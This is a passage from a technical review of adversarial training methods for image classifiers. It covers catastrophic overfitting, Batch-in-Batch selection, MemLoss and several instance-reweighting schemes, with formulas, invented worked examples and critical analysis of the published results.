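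Distortion here is the share of images, among those the model classifies correctly at both ends of the line, that it misclassifies at one or more of 100 points along it. In one run of single-step training with a random start, distortion appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. At about epoch 45 the distortion went away and robustness returned. Shortly after epoch 70, the distortion and the collapse in accuracy both came back for good. PGD-2 training and TRADES never showed distortion. The timing is good evidence that distortion and the loss of robustness go together, but it doesn't show which causes the other.

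The remedy is to check the line. After computing the single-step direction, Kim and colleagues test $c$ evenly spaced points along it and train on the nearest one that the model misclassifies. If it gets all of them right, they train on the full step. Each check needs only a forward pass, which is much cheaper than another gradient. With this rule the collapse did not occur, and accuracy under PGD-7 on the training images came close to 100%, as it did for multi-step training. (That says little about test images, given how strongly adversarial training overfits.)

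Two later papers give evidence on whether the distance should differ between images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports training on subsets of CIFAR-10 sorted by the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. As the step size grew, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients, which supports giving those images shorter steps. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) compares Kim and colleagues' checkpoint method with one that keeps the loss close to linear. Both methods could use larger perturbation limits without collapsing, but the checkpoint method was less robust.

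### Making several copies and selecting among them

Kim and colleagues' checkpoints all lie on one line. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, instead start several attacks from different places around the image and then choose among the results. A training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of images and duplicate it $m$ times.
2. Give the $m$ duplicates of each image different starting perturbations.
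3. Attack all of them in parallel, with N-FGSM or PGD-10.
4. Run the current model on the results and apply a selection rule.
5. Update the parameters on whatever the rule has kept.

The starting points come from *Latin hypercube sampling*, which spreads a few points evenly over a space with many dimensions. With four copies and a range of ±8/255, the method divides the range for each of the 3,072 colour values into four slices (−8 to −4, −4 to 0, 0 to 4, and 4 to 8, in units of 1/255). For each colour value, it randomly assigns one slice to each copy and draws a random value from that slice, so no two copies share a slice for the same colour value. Independent random starts would often put two copies close together on a given value. To save time, all the images in a batch share the same set of $m$ starting perturbations. With N-FGSM, the range is ±16/255, the wider noise that de Jorge and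 colleagues use by default.

Wu and colleagues test three selection rules:

- CP (checkpoint) adapts Kim and colleagues' rule. It keeps one copy per image, the misclassified one whose largest pixel change is smallest. If the model gets every copy right, it keeps the copy with the largest change.
- GS (greedy selection) keeps every misclassified copy and drops the rest.
- BG (balanced greedy) does the same as GS, but the clean image also enters the pool, and stays if the model misclassifies it.

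Take an invented image of only a few pixels, with four N-FGSM copies whose largest pixel changes are 19, 14, 22 and 17 levels out of 255. Hold those distances fixed and let the model improve:

| Model's mistakes | CP keeps | GS keeps | BG keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image and all four copies | Copy 2 | Copies 1, 2, 3, 4 | Clean image and copies 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Copies 1, 3 and 4 | Copy 4 | Copies 1, 3, 4 | Copies 1, 3, 4 |
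| None | Copy 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

The image always counts once under CP, but under GS its count falls from four copies to none, so GS is also a crude weighting scheme that favours the images that are hardest for the model. Friendly training (FAT) does nearly the reverse. It softens the attack on images where the model is easily fooled and attacks the others at full strength, whereas GS trains on several copies of the images where the model is easily fooled and leaves out the others.

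On real images, unlike the toy image, CP comes close to picking a misclassified copy at random, because the largest pixel change hardly differs between copies. In almost every N-FGSM copy of an image with 3,072 colour values, at least one value changes by within a few hundredths of a level of the maximum, 24/255. PGD copies nearly always reach their limit exactly. This may be why CP changes the results so little.

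### What Batch-in-Batch achieved

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-50, for a WideResNet-28-10 at a limit of 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Attack and rule | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM, no selection | 77.15 / 44.82 | 91.48 / 42.03 | 48.75 / 23.75 |
| N-FGSM, CP | 79.22 / 43.91 | 89.84 / 42.56 | 49.02 / 24.32 |
| N-FGSM, GS | 76.09 / 47.11 | 90.16 / 55.37 | 51.66 / 23.14 |
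| N-FGSM, BG | 79.14 / 46.72 | 94.37 / 51.48 | 53.71 / 21.39 |
| PGD-10, no selection | 77.89 / 46.33 | 92.58 / 51.64 | 51.48 / 25.23 |
| PGD-10, CP | 78.61 / 46.39 | 91.72 / 50.78 | 50.47 / 25.76 |
| PGD-10, GS | 76.56 / 49.61 | 91.33 / 59.38 | 50.31 / 23.44 |
| PGD-10, BG | 77.54 / 48.34 | 91.61 / 60.08 | 52.03 / 22.27 |

The largest gain is on SVHN, where GS raises N-FGSM from 42.03% to 55.37%, above plain PGD-10. With the smaller PreActResNet-18, the gain is about half as large, from 44.14% to 51.07%, and plain PGD-10 is still better at 53.06%. On CIFAR-10, the gains at this limit are two to four points. At 16/255 with the large network, GS does not improve N-FGSM (26.17% without it, 26.02% with it).

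On CIFAR-100, GS and BG make the large network less robust with either attack. These results contradict the claim in Wu and colleagues' abstract that their framework consistently raises robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop. The first is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth of CIFAR-10's number, so dropping useful ones hurts more. The second is that GS and BG produce larger batches than CP, which may harm generalisation.

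The explanation about lost images doesn't fit well with how GS works. GS drops an image only when the model resists every attack on it. That probably doesn't happen for many training images, at least for much of the run, since the model resists attacks on only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 test images. The problem may instead be the extra copies of hard images that GS keeps. Training on CIFAR-10 cut down to 500 images per class would help distinguish these explanations.

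Spreading the starting points evenly with a Latin hypercube adds little. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, N-FGSM scored 26.16% alone, 28.91% with GS and ordinary random starts, and 29.14% with GS and the Latin hypercube. PGD-10 scored 30.70%, 32.52% and 33.36% in the same three setups. For both methods, the gain from the Latin hypercube is no larger than the variation between runs.

More copies do help. On SVHN, all three rules eventually beat plain N-FGSM as $m$ increased. CP was the least sensitive to $m$. BG gradually caught up with GS in robust accuracy, since one clean image matters less in a larger pool.

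A training step with GS, N-FGSM and four copies takes about twice as long as a plain N-FGSM step. It takes less than four times as long because the attacks run in parallel and GS keeps fewer copies as the model improves. It is still faster than using PGD. In the 16/255 experiment, a step with selection took 0.16 seconds using N-FGSM and 0.65 seconds using PGD-10.

It is unclear how much of these gains would remain under a stricter test. Wu and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, and their appendix has only loss plots and more PGD-50 tables. Selection may also change how well an attack like PGD-50 works, since Wu and colleagues find smoother loss plots and less confident predictions. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, methods differ in how much accuracy they lose from PGD-10 to AutoAttack, and some of the CIFAR-10 gains are no larger than those differences. The 13-point gain on SVHN is much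 less likely to vanish entirely.

They also chose the best epoch for each model by its PGD-50 accuracy on the test set. This inflates the results of every method, especially erratic ones. Some of the clean accuracies look erratic. A larger limit should normally lower clean accuracy, but for the PreActResNet-18 trained on SVHN with BG and PGD-10, it rises from 94.29% at a limit of 6/255 to 95.61% at 8/255, then falls to 86.19% at 10/255.

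Weight averaging is an alternative that takes less computation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of PGD training under PGD-50 by about eight points. GS raised accuracy by about three points, from 48.44% to 51.76%, with a similar network. The two methods could well be combined, but Wu and colleagues compare selection only with plain training. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the dataset, the limit and the network, and suspect that the selection rules are too crude.

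### Reusing old copies

All these methods discard their copies after one update. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) keep them for another epoch in *MemLoss*. They worry that a network adjusts its boundary to the current copies and becomes vulnerable again to earlier ones. They show this with a small network on a two-dimensional problem, where the boundary from epoch 116 fits that epoch's copies but misclassifies some from epoch 115.

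MemLoss adds a term to an existing objective such as TRADES. If $x''$ is the copy of image $x$ from the previous epoch, the term is

$$\beta' \, \big(1 - p_y(x'')\big) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'')\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction on the old copy is from the prediction on the clean image, and $p_y(x'')$ is the probability that the model gives the true class on the old copy. An old copy that the model now handles with 90% probability gets a factor of 0.1, and one at 20% gets 0.8. The old copy needs no new attack, but the program has to store it and run the network on it again. Mahdi and colleagues tried going back several epochs and found that one worked best.

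Unlike Wu and colleagues, they tested with AutoAttack. Each cell again shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for a ResNet-18 (PreActResNet-18 on SVHN) at 8/255. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is meant to avoid needlessly large margins.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.85 / 48.84 | 54.26 / 21.98 | 90.49 / 49.65 |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08 / 49.79 | 56.81 / 24.24 | 90.10 / 51.58 |
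| HAT | 84.35 / 47.41 | 55.99 / 21.74 | 91.79 / 51.13 |
| HAT with MemLoss | 85.51 / 49.24 | 59.84 / 22.76 | 91.40 / 51.71 |

MemLoss raises robust accuracy by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and on CIFAR-100, where GS failed, it also raises clean accuracy. The extra term seems to do more than strengthen the penalty, because a stronger TRADES penalty normally lowers clean accuracy, and when Mahdi and colleagues varied β for both methods, MemLoss was more robust at similar clean accuracy. However, they also picked the best checkpoint on the test set, using PGD-20, and they report one figure per setting without the spread between runs, so a one-point difference could be due to chance.

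The factor $1 - p_y(x'')$ may contribute very little. On CIFAR-10, MemLoss reached 84.52% clean and 48.87% robust accuracy with the factor, and 83.54% and 48.60% without it. Mahdi and colleagues also changed β and β′ between those two runs, so the small difference might not come from the factor.

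## How are examples weighted?

MemLoss uses the factor $1 - p_y(x'')$ to weight adversarial copies from the previous epoch. Most weighting methods instead weight the current copy, multiplying either its loss or the TRADES penalty, which grows as the prediction changes under attack. The weight usually comes from a fixed formula applied to something the model has just computed, such as a probability or a number of attack steps. A few methods derive the weights by solving an optimisation problem.

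We can compare the formulas using six invented images, each belonging to one of three classes and attacked with PGD-10. Each cell lists the model's probability for the true class, followed by its probabilities for the two wrong classes.

| Image | Clean image | Perturbed copy after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.85, 0.10 |
| Fooled at step 4 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.65, 0.20 |
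| Fooled at step 5 | 0.65, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 |
| Fooled at step 6 | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 |
| Fooled at step 10 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 |
| Never fooled | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |

### MART: the clean prediction

MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) dates from 2020 and gives the most weight to images that the model gets wrong without any attack. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write its objective as

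$$\sum_i \Big[ -\log p_{y_i}(x'_i) - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y_i} p_k(x'_i)\big) + \beta \, \big(1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)\big) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'_i)\big) \Big],$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed copy of $x$. The first two terms train on the copy. One raises the probability of the true class and the other lowers that of the strongest wrong class. The last term is the TRADES penalty, and only this term carries the weight. For the image fooled at step 4, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.55 and the weight is 0.40. For the image that the attack never fools, they are 0.095 and 0.05. The weight therefore widens the ratio between the two penalties from about 6 to about 46.

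It isn't clear that the penalty should have more weight on images where $p_y(x)$, the model's probability for the correct label, is low. The penalty pulls the clean and perturbed predictions together without regard to which label is correct, so on a misclassified image it partly stabilises the mistake. Yang and colleagues derive the opposite weight, $p_y(x)$, from the fact that an attack can only cause a new error on an image that the model would otherwise classify correctly. They show that the error rate under attack is at most the clean error rate plus twice the average of $p_y(x)$ over all images, counting it as zero for images whose prediction an attack can't change.

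The bound holds with two classes but can fail with three, because a model can correctly predict "cat" with a probability of 0.4, and twice 0.4 is less than the one error that the attack causes. Replacing the factor of 2 with the number of classes would fix the bound. In practice, the constant is absorbed into β, so the mistake is not a flaw in the method itself.

CoW (confidence-weighted regularisation) had 88.53% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.17% for MART, and almost the same accuracy under a PGD attack with adaptive steps (56.15% against 56.30%). Yang and colleagues infer that MART's weight is a poor choice. But CoW also replaces MART's loss on perturbed copies with a loss on clean images, which should raise clean accuracy by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

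In reruns, MART shows only a small gain over standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 is 57.84%, against 57.50% for standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy is four points lower. Both models use weight averaging, which helps standard adversarial training more than it helps MART. Without weight averaging, MART leads by 55.67% to 54.15%.

### GAIRAT: the number of attack steps

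GAIRAT bases its weight on κ, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model. With at most $K$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

Computing κ adds almost no work to the attack. Before each step, the program checks whether the model still classifies the current copy correctly, and if so adds one to κ. The attack runs to the end as usual, except in GAIR-FAT, which uses the early-stopped copies from friendly training.

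When $K = 10$, the weight is $1/(1 + e^{2\kappa - 10 - 2\lambda})$, where κ is the number of steps. With λ = 0, it falls smoothly from about 1 at zero steps to 0.88 at four, 0.5 at five, 0.12 at six and 0.00005 at ten, so nearly all the change happens within a couple of steps of the midpoint. Setting λ to −1 moves the midpoint from five steps to four, and a very large λ gives every image a weight of 1, which is standard adversarial training.

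The program then divides each weight by the total for the batch. In a batch of the six invented images, the one the model gets wrong before the attack would count 2.4 times as much as in standard training. The two images with a count of ten would keep about a ten-thousandth of their usual influence, which is close to dropping them.

An image that the model misclassifies without any attack always has κ = 0 and so gets the largest weight. The theory in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* doesn't require this. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues note that such images could be discarded as outliers if they lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, but they chose not to consider outliers. A mislabelled training image would therefore keep the largest weight for as long as the model predicted its real class.

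Step counts are not very informative while the network still performs poorly, so training begins with a *burn-in* period in which all examples have equal weight. This period lasted for the first 30 of 100 epochs in the ResNet-18 experiments. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and say that the best choice of weights is an open question.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% with standard adversarial training to 57.81% at the best checkpoint, while clean accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%. GAIR-FAT improved both figures over the standard model, to 56.21% and 88.59%. Compared with PGD-20, a somewhat stronger PGD attack with five random starts of 40 steps each lowered the standard model's accuracy by 0.7 points, GAIRAT's by 2.2 and GAIR-FAT's by 2.7. So even among PGD attacks, part of the advantage depends on the version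 used.

### MAIL: the margin between probabilities

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Qizhou Wang, Liu et al., 2021) criticizes the step count as coarse. With ten steps, it takes only eleven values. GAIRAT checks the prediction before each step, so an image misclassified only after the tenth step gets κ = 10, the same as an image that is never misclassified. On CIFAR-10, some of the images with the maximum count were vulnerable, yet GAIRAT gave them almost no weight. Images with counts of seven and nine also had similar probabilities.

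The other objection is that the count depends on the route the attack takes. Wang and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps on one image. The loss stopped rising at about the fourteenth step and the attack never fooled the model, so the count was 50. A variant of PGD with momentum and a step size chosen by search followed a similar path, but the loss kept rising and the attack fooled the model at the fifteenth step. With $K = 50$ and λ = 0, GAIRAT's weight for this image would be about 0.00005 using the first attack and about 0.98 using the second.

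Their method is MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning). It measures the *probabilistic margin*, the gap between the true class's probability and the largest probability of any other class:

$$M = p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma (M - m_0)}}.$$

The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at the decision boundary. It uses probabilities rather than logits because typical gaps between logits can be far larger for one class than for another. The constant $m_0$ is the margin at which the weight reaches one half, and γ sets how sharply the weight changes around that point. As in GAIRAT, the program rescales the weights within each batch after a burn-in period, which lasts 74 epochs here.

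MAIL-AT puts the weight on the ordinary adversarial loss, with γ = 10 and $m_0 = -0.5$. MAIL-TRADES puts it on the TRADES penalty, with γ = 2 and $m_0 = 0$. Here are the weights for the six invented images before rescaling, using the margin on the perturbed copy:

| Image | Margin | GAIRAT, λ = 0 | MAIL-AT | MAIL-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
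| Fooled at step 4 | −0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Fooled at step 5 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Fooled at step 6 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Fooled at step 10 | −0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.011 | 0.52 |
| Never fooled | 0.70 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 | 0.20 |

MAIL-AT does give the last two images different weights, by a factor of about 1,800. But both weights are tiny compared with the first image's, and even a copy exactly on the decision boundary gets a weight of less than 0.01. With these settings, MAIL-AT trains mostly on copies that the model gets wrong with some confidence. MAIL-TRADES spreads weight much more evenly, and its largest weight in the table is about four times its smallest.

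The margin also only partly answers the objection about the attack's route, because it doesn't depend on how the attack reached a given copy but still depends on which copy it reached. In the example with 50 steps, PGD got stuck at a copy that the model still classified correctly. The margin there is positive, so MAIL-AT would give the image a weight below 0.01 and make much the same mistake as GAIRAT. Using the margin on the clean image avoids this because it requires no attack. Wang and colleagues tried both margins on a ResNet-18, and the clean one did almost as well, with 55.00% accuracy under PGD-100 compared with 55.25% for the margin on the adversarial copy. Both were about a point better than step counts, which gave 54.14%.

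### EWAT: the entropy of the prediction

Entropy-weighted adversarial training (EWAT) makes the weight proportional to the entropy of the model's prediction on the perturbed copy:

$$H(x') = -\sum_k p_k(x') \log p_k(x').$$

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, which gives 1.10 for three classes. It doesn't depend on which class is correct.

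EWAT's entropy weights rank the images quite differently. Of the six, the image that the model gets wrong before the attack has the lowest entropy, 0.52, because the model assigns high probability to the wrong class. The image that fools the model only at step 10 has the highest, 1.01. GAIRAT gives the former its largest weight and the latter practically none. EWAT therefore comes closer than GAIRAT or MAIL to favouring copies near the boundary on either side, although its weights vary only by a factor of two in this example. With ten or a hundred classes, entropy is a looser guide to closeness to the boundary, since one class can lead clearly while the remaining probability is widely spread.

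### Vulnerability-aware reweighting: two measures multiplied

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine MART's measure with the TRADES penalty. Their weight is

$$w = a \, e^{-b \, p_y(x)} \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\big) + c .$$

The exponential is large when the model gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. The paper treats this as a sign that the image resembles another class, as with cats and dogs. The divergence is large when the attack changes the prediction a lot. Here the divergence only scales the loss, and training doesn't try to reduce it directly. The constant $c$ sets a minimum weight so that every image contributes to training.

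VIR-AT, the version that weights the ordinary adversarial loss, uses $a = 7$, $b = 10$ and $c = 0.007$ and switches the weights on at epoch 76. The image that the model misclassifies before the attack then gets a weight of 0.12, and the image on which the attack never fools the model gets 0.007. The ratio is about 17, compared with about 22,000 under GAIRAT. The floor, $c$, accounts for most of that difference.

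The published algorithm doesn't rescale these weights to average 1. For the six invented images, they average 0.03, so switching them on would shrink the updates from the loss by a factor of more than 30 while leaving weight decay unchanged. The effect on real data would depend on how many images the model gets badly wrong. Some of the benefit might come from this change in step size, which happens just as the learning rate also drops.

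On a ResNet-18, VIR-AT raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 51.58% with equal weights to 56.42%, and clean accuracy from 84.12% to 84.59%. Under PGD-100, the exponential alone gave 54.50% and the divergence alone gave 51.17%. Fakorede and colleagues conclude that the two measures work best together.

The results for VIR-TRADES are harder to interpret. It multiplies the penalty by weights that are never below 1.6, on top of a base strength of 5, so every image has a penalty strength of at least 8. The TRADES baseline for the same network uses 4. VIR-TRADES raises robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 52.07% to 54.86% and lowers clean accuracy from 83.56% to 82.03%, but a stronger penalty with equal weights would also raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Showing that the weighting helps would require a comparison with TRADES at a strength of 8 or more.

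### ARoW: the perturbed prediction

Yang and colleagues' main method is ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation). It weights the TRADES penalty by one minus the true class's probability on the perturbed copy, the same factor that MemLoss applies to old copies:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_{\mathrm{smooth}}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + 2\beta \, \big(1 - p_{y_i}(x'_i)\big) \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i) \,\|\, f_\theta(x'_i)\big) \Big].$$

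The first term is a cross-entropy loss on the clean image with *label smoothing*, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. Yang and colleagues smooth the labels because the weights depend on the model's probabilities, which ordinary cross-entropy tends to make too extreme.

The weight comes from a bound on the error rate under attack. TRADES penalises any change in the prediction, but a change only causes an error if the new prediction is wrong. When the prediction is wrong, the true class has at most half the probability, so $2(1 - p_y(x'))$ is at least 1. Multiplying the penalty by this expression therefore keeps the bound valid, and it reduces the penalty where the true class has more than half the probability. The bound holds for any number of classes, unlike the one behind CoW. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the final objective is not an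 upper bound on the error rate, because the divergence can be less than 1 when the prediction changes.

ARoW regularises less robust images more heavily than robust ones, as its paper's title says. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, β is 3, so the multiplier on the divergence runs from 0 to 6, while TRADES uses 6 for every image. ARoW's regularisation is therefore as strong as that of TRADES on the most vulnerable adversarial copies and weaker on the rest. This probably explains why ARoW has higher clean accuracy (87.65% compared with 85.86%), although label smoothing accounts for 0.8 points of the gain.

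The best evidence for the weighting comes from an experiment in which Yang and colleagues varied β on a ResNet-18. At almost the same clean accuracy (82.53% for ARoW and 82.41% for TRADES), ARoW had 55.08% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack and TRADES had 52.68%.

They also checked which images benefit. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by the probability that a standard adversarially trained network gave the true class under attack, and counted how many withstood PGD-10:

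| True class's probability under attack | Robust with TRADES | Robust with ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 |

Of the 166 images gained, 103 are in the two most vulnerable groups, which the weighting is meant to help. The easiest group loses nothing, although its penalty is weaker.

For the six invented images, these are the weights from the last three formulas alongside MART's:

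| Image | MART | EWAT | VIR-AT | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.121 | 0.95 |
| Fooled at step 4 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.017 | 0.85 |
| Fooled at step 5 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Fooled at step 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.75 |
| Fooled at step 10 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.008 | 0.60 |
| Never fooled | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.007 | 0.20 |

(The ARoW column leaves out the factor 2β, and the EWAT column gives the entropy itself.)

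### How large are the gains under PGD?

Each row gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and then accuracy under PGD, for networks of almost the same size. The baseline is TRADES for ARoW and standard adversarial training for the other methods.

| Method | Network | Attack | Baseline | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART, rerun by Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | 87.02 / 57.50 | 83.17 / 57.84 |
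| GAIRAT | WideResNet-32-10 | PGD-20 | 86.92 / 51.96 | 85.75 / 57.81 |
| MAIL-AT | WideResNet-32-10 | PGD-100 | 87.80 / 49.43 | 84.83 / 58.86 |
| VIR-AT | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-100 | 86.17 / 54.45 | 87.13 / 59.82 |
| ARoW | WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-20 | 85.86 / 56.79 | 87.65 / 58.38 |

The weighted models all score between 57.8% and 59.8%. Standard adversarial training ranges from 49.4% to 57.5%, so the gain a paper reports depends mainly on the strength of its baseline. MAIL-AT has the largest gain and the weakest baseline. The runs by Yang and colleagues, which all used weight averaging, have the strongest baseline.

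### Learned weights and doubly robust reweighting

All these formulas contain constants that someone must choose. Zeng and colleagues (2021) proposed a learnable weighted minimax risk to defend against attackers who concentrate on vulnerable images. It puts more weight on images that the model misclassifies or nearly misclassifies, and training adjusts these weights along with the model. Holtz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, learn a function that computes an image's weight from its margins.

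Holtz and colleagues treat weighting as a *bilevel* problem, made up of two linked optimisations. One fits the classifier using the current weights, and the other fits the function that sets the weights. Choosing the weights and the classifier together to minimise the weighted loss would fail, because the easiest way to do that is to put all the weight on whichever image already has the lowest loss.

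Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, avoid this by having the weights work against the classifier. They regard earlier schemes, including that of Zeng and colleagues, as heuristics without a guarantee. In their version, an adversary picks the worst perturbation of each image and also the worst weighting of the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta) - r \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log(n w_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

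Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the perturbed copy of image $i$. The second sum measures how far the weights are from equal, and $r$ sets the penalty for unequal weights. Without this penalty, the adversary would put all the weight on the image with the highest loss, which makes training unstable and usually hurts performance on the rest of the data.

With it, the worst weights have an exact formula. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that they sum to 1, gives

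$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i / r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / r}} .$$

Substituting these weights back into the objective leaves a single quantity for the classifier to minimise:

$$r \log \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i / r} \Big).$$

This approaches the ordinary average loss as $r$ grows and the highest single loss as $r$ shrinks to zero. For the cross-entropy loss, the weight is proportional to $p_y(x')^{-1/r}$. At $r = 1$, the invented image that the model gets wrong before the attack counts 16 times as much as the one on which the attack never fools the model. At $r = 5$, it counts 1.7 times as much.

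The formula uses the size of the loss, so the blocking effect could weaken it. Mislabelled images are probably a bigger problem, because their loss would stay high and give them large weights. A small $r$ would make this worse.

The objective is the logarithm of an average over the whole training set, so putting one batch's average inside the logarithm gives a biased gradient. Sow and colleagues correct for this by keeping a running average across batches. They also replace the attack's hard limit with a smooth penalty that rises steeply near the limit, so that they can compute how the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. They prove that the resulting algorithm converges under standard assumptions.

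The gap in robust accuracy between classes partly motivated Sow and colleagues. They point out that a standard adversarially trained model can have an average robust accuracy of 49% on CIFAR-10 but only 14% on its weakest class, so an attacker who chose which images to attack would succeed far more often than one who picked them at random. When some classes have few training images, robust accuracy on the worst class can be zero. Sow and colleagues report that their method improves overall robustness under PGD on CIFAR-10 by 3.5%, with most of the gain on the vulnerable images. The method weights individual images without using class labels, so any benefit to a weak class comes from its images having higher losses.

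### Probabilistic Adversarial Training: less weight on the worst cases

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Andi Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) arrive at weights that fall as the loss rises, because they aim for *probabilistic robustness* rather than robustness to every permitted perturbation. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model still classifies an image correctly after random noise, which they draw from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the image.

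This probability has a simple lower bound. If noise fools the model, the true class has at most half the probability, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The average loss under noise is therefore at least 0.69 times the share of noisy copies that fool the model, which gives

$$\text{probabilistic robustness} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{average loss under random noise}}{0.69} .$$

An average loss of 0.07, for example, guarantees about 90%. Andi Zhang and colleagues state the bound in terms of how far apart two distributions are, one favouring points near the image and the other favouring points with a high loss. When expanded, the bound also reduces to the average loss under random noise.

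Andi Zhang and colleagues train on copies generated by an attack rather than by random noise. The attack draws copies from a distribution that multiplies the noise density by $e^{c\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss and $c$ is a constant, so high-loss copies turn up more often than they would under plain noise. To estimate an average over plain noise from this sample, each copy is given a weight proportional to $e^{-c\ell}$, a standard statistical technique called *importance sampling*. The exponent is negative because it corrects for the attack's bias toward high loss, whereas Sow and colleagues get a positive exponent because they want the worst case rather than an average.

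The argument assumes many copies of the same image. That would take a lot of computation, so the actual algorithm makes one copy of each image in a batch of 256 and compares the weights across images. The correct formula would then include an extra factor for each image, the average of $e^{c\ell}$ over its own noisy copies. This factor is large for vulnerable images and makes up for their small $e^{-c\ell}$. But it also takes a lot of computation, and the algorithm leaves it out.

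Without the factor, a large $c$ causes what they call *catastrophic weight collapse*. The weights of hard images drop to nearly zero, so the model trains almost entirely on the easiest images in the batch, which defeats the purpose of adversarial training. With $c = 5$, the invented image on which the attack never fools the model would get 97% of the total weight. To prevent this, they replace $c$ in the weights with a much smaller number, 0.001, but keep $c = 0.42$ in the attack. The weights still favour easy images, which they expect to reduce robust overfitting by giving outliers and mislabelled images less influence.

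Here is how the six images would count under both methods, with the weights scaled to average 1:

| Image | Loss | Doubly robust, $r = 1$ | Doubly robust, $r = 5$ | Probabilistic, 0.42 | Probabilistic, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 3.00 | 3.04 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| Fooled at step 4 | 1.90 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| Fooled at step 5 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 1.000 |
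| Fooled at step 6 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Fooled at step 10 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.001 |
| Never fooled | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 1.61 | 1.001 |

At the value used, the weights are nearly equal. A copy with a loss of 10, where the model gives the true class a probability of one in 22,000, gets only 1% less weight than a copy with zero loss.

Their own analysis of the batch version fits this. For each image, the algorithm in effect minimises

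$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \ell}\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.42 - 0.001 = 0.419,$$

where the average is over random noise. This has the same form as the doubly robust objective, with noisy copies of one image in place of the training images, and it emphasises high losses. Only at λ = 0 would it be the plain average that the theory set out to minimise. The sampling is approximate as well. With their step size of 0.3, drawing properly from the intended distribution would require adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at each step, and the algorithm adds 0.001. The attack is therefore much closer to ordinary gradient ascent with a penalty on distance than to random sampling.

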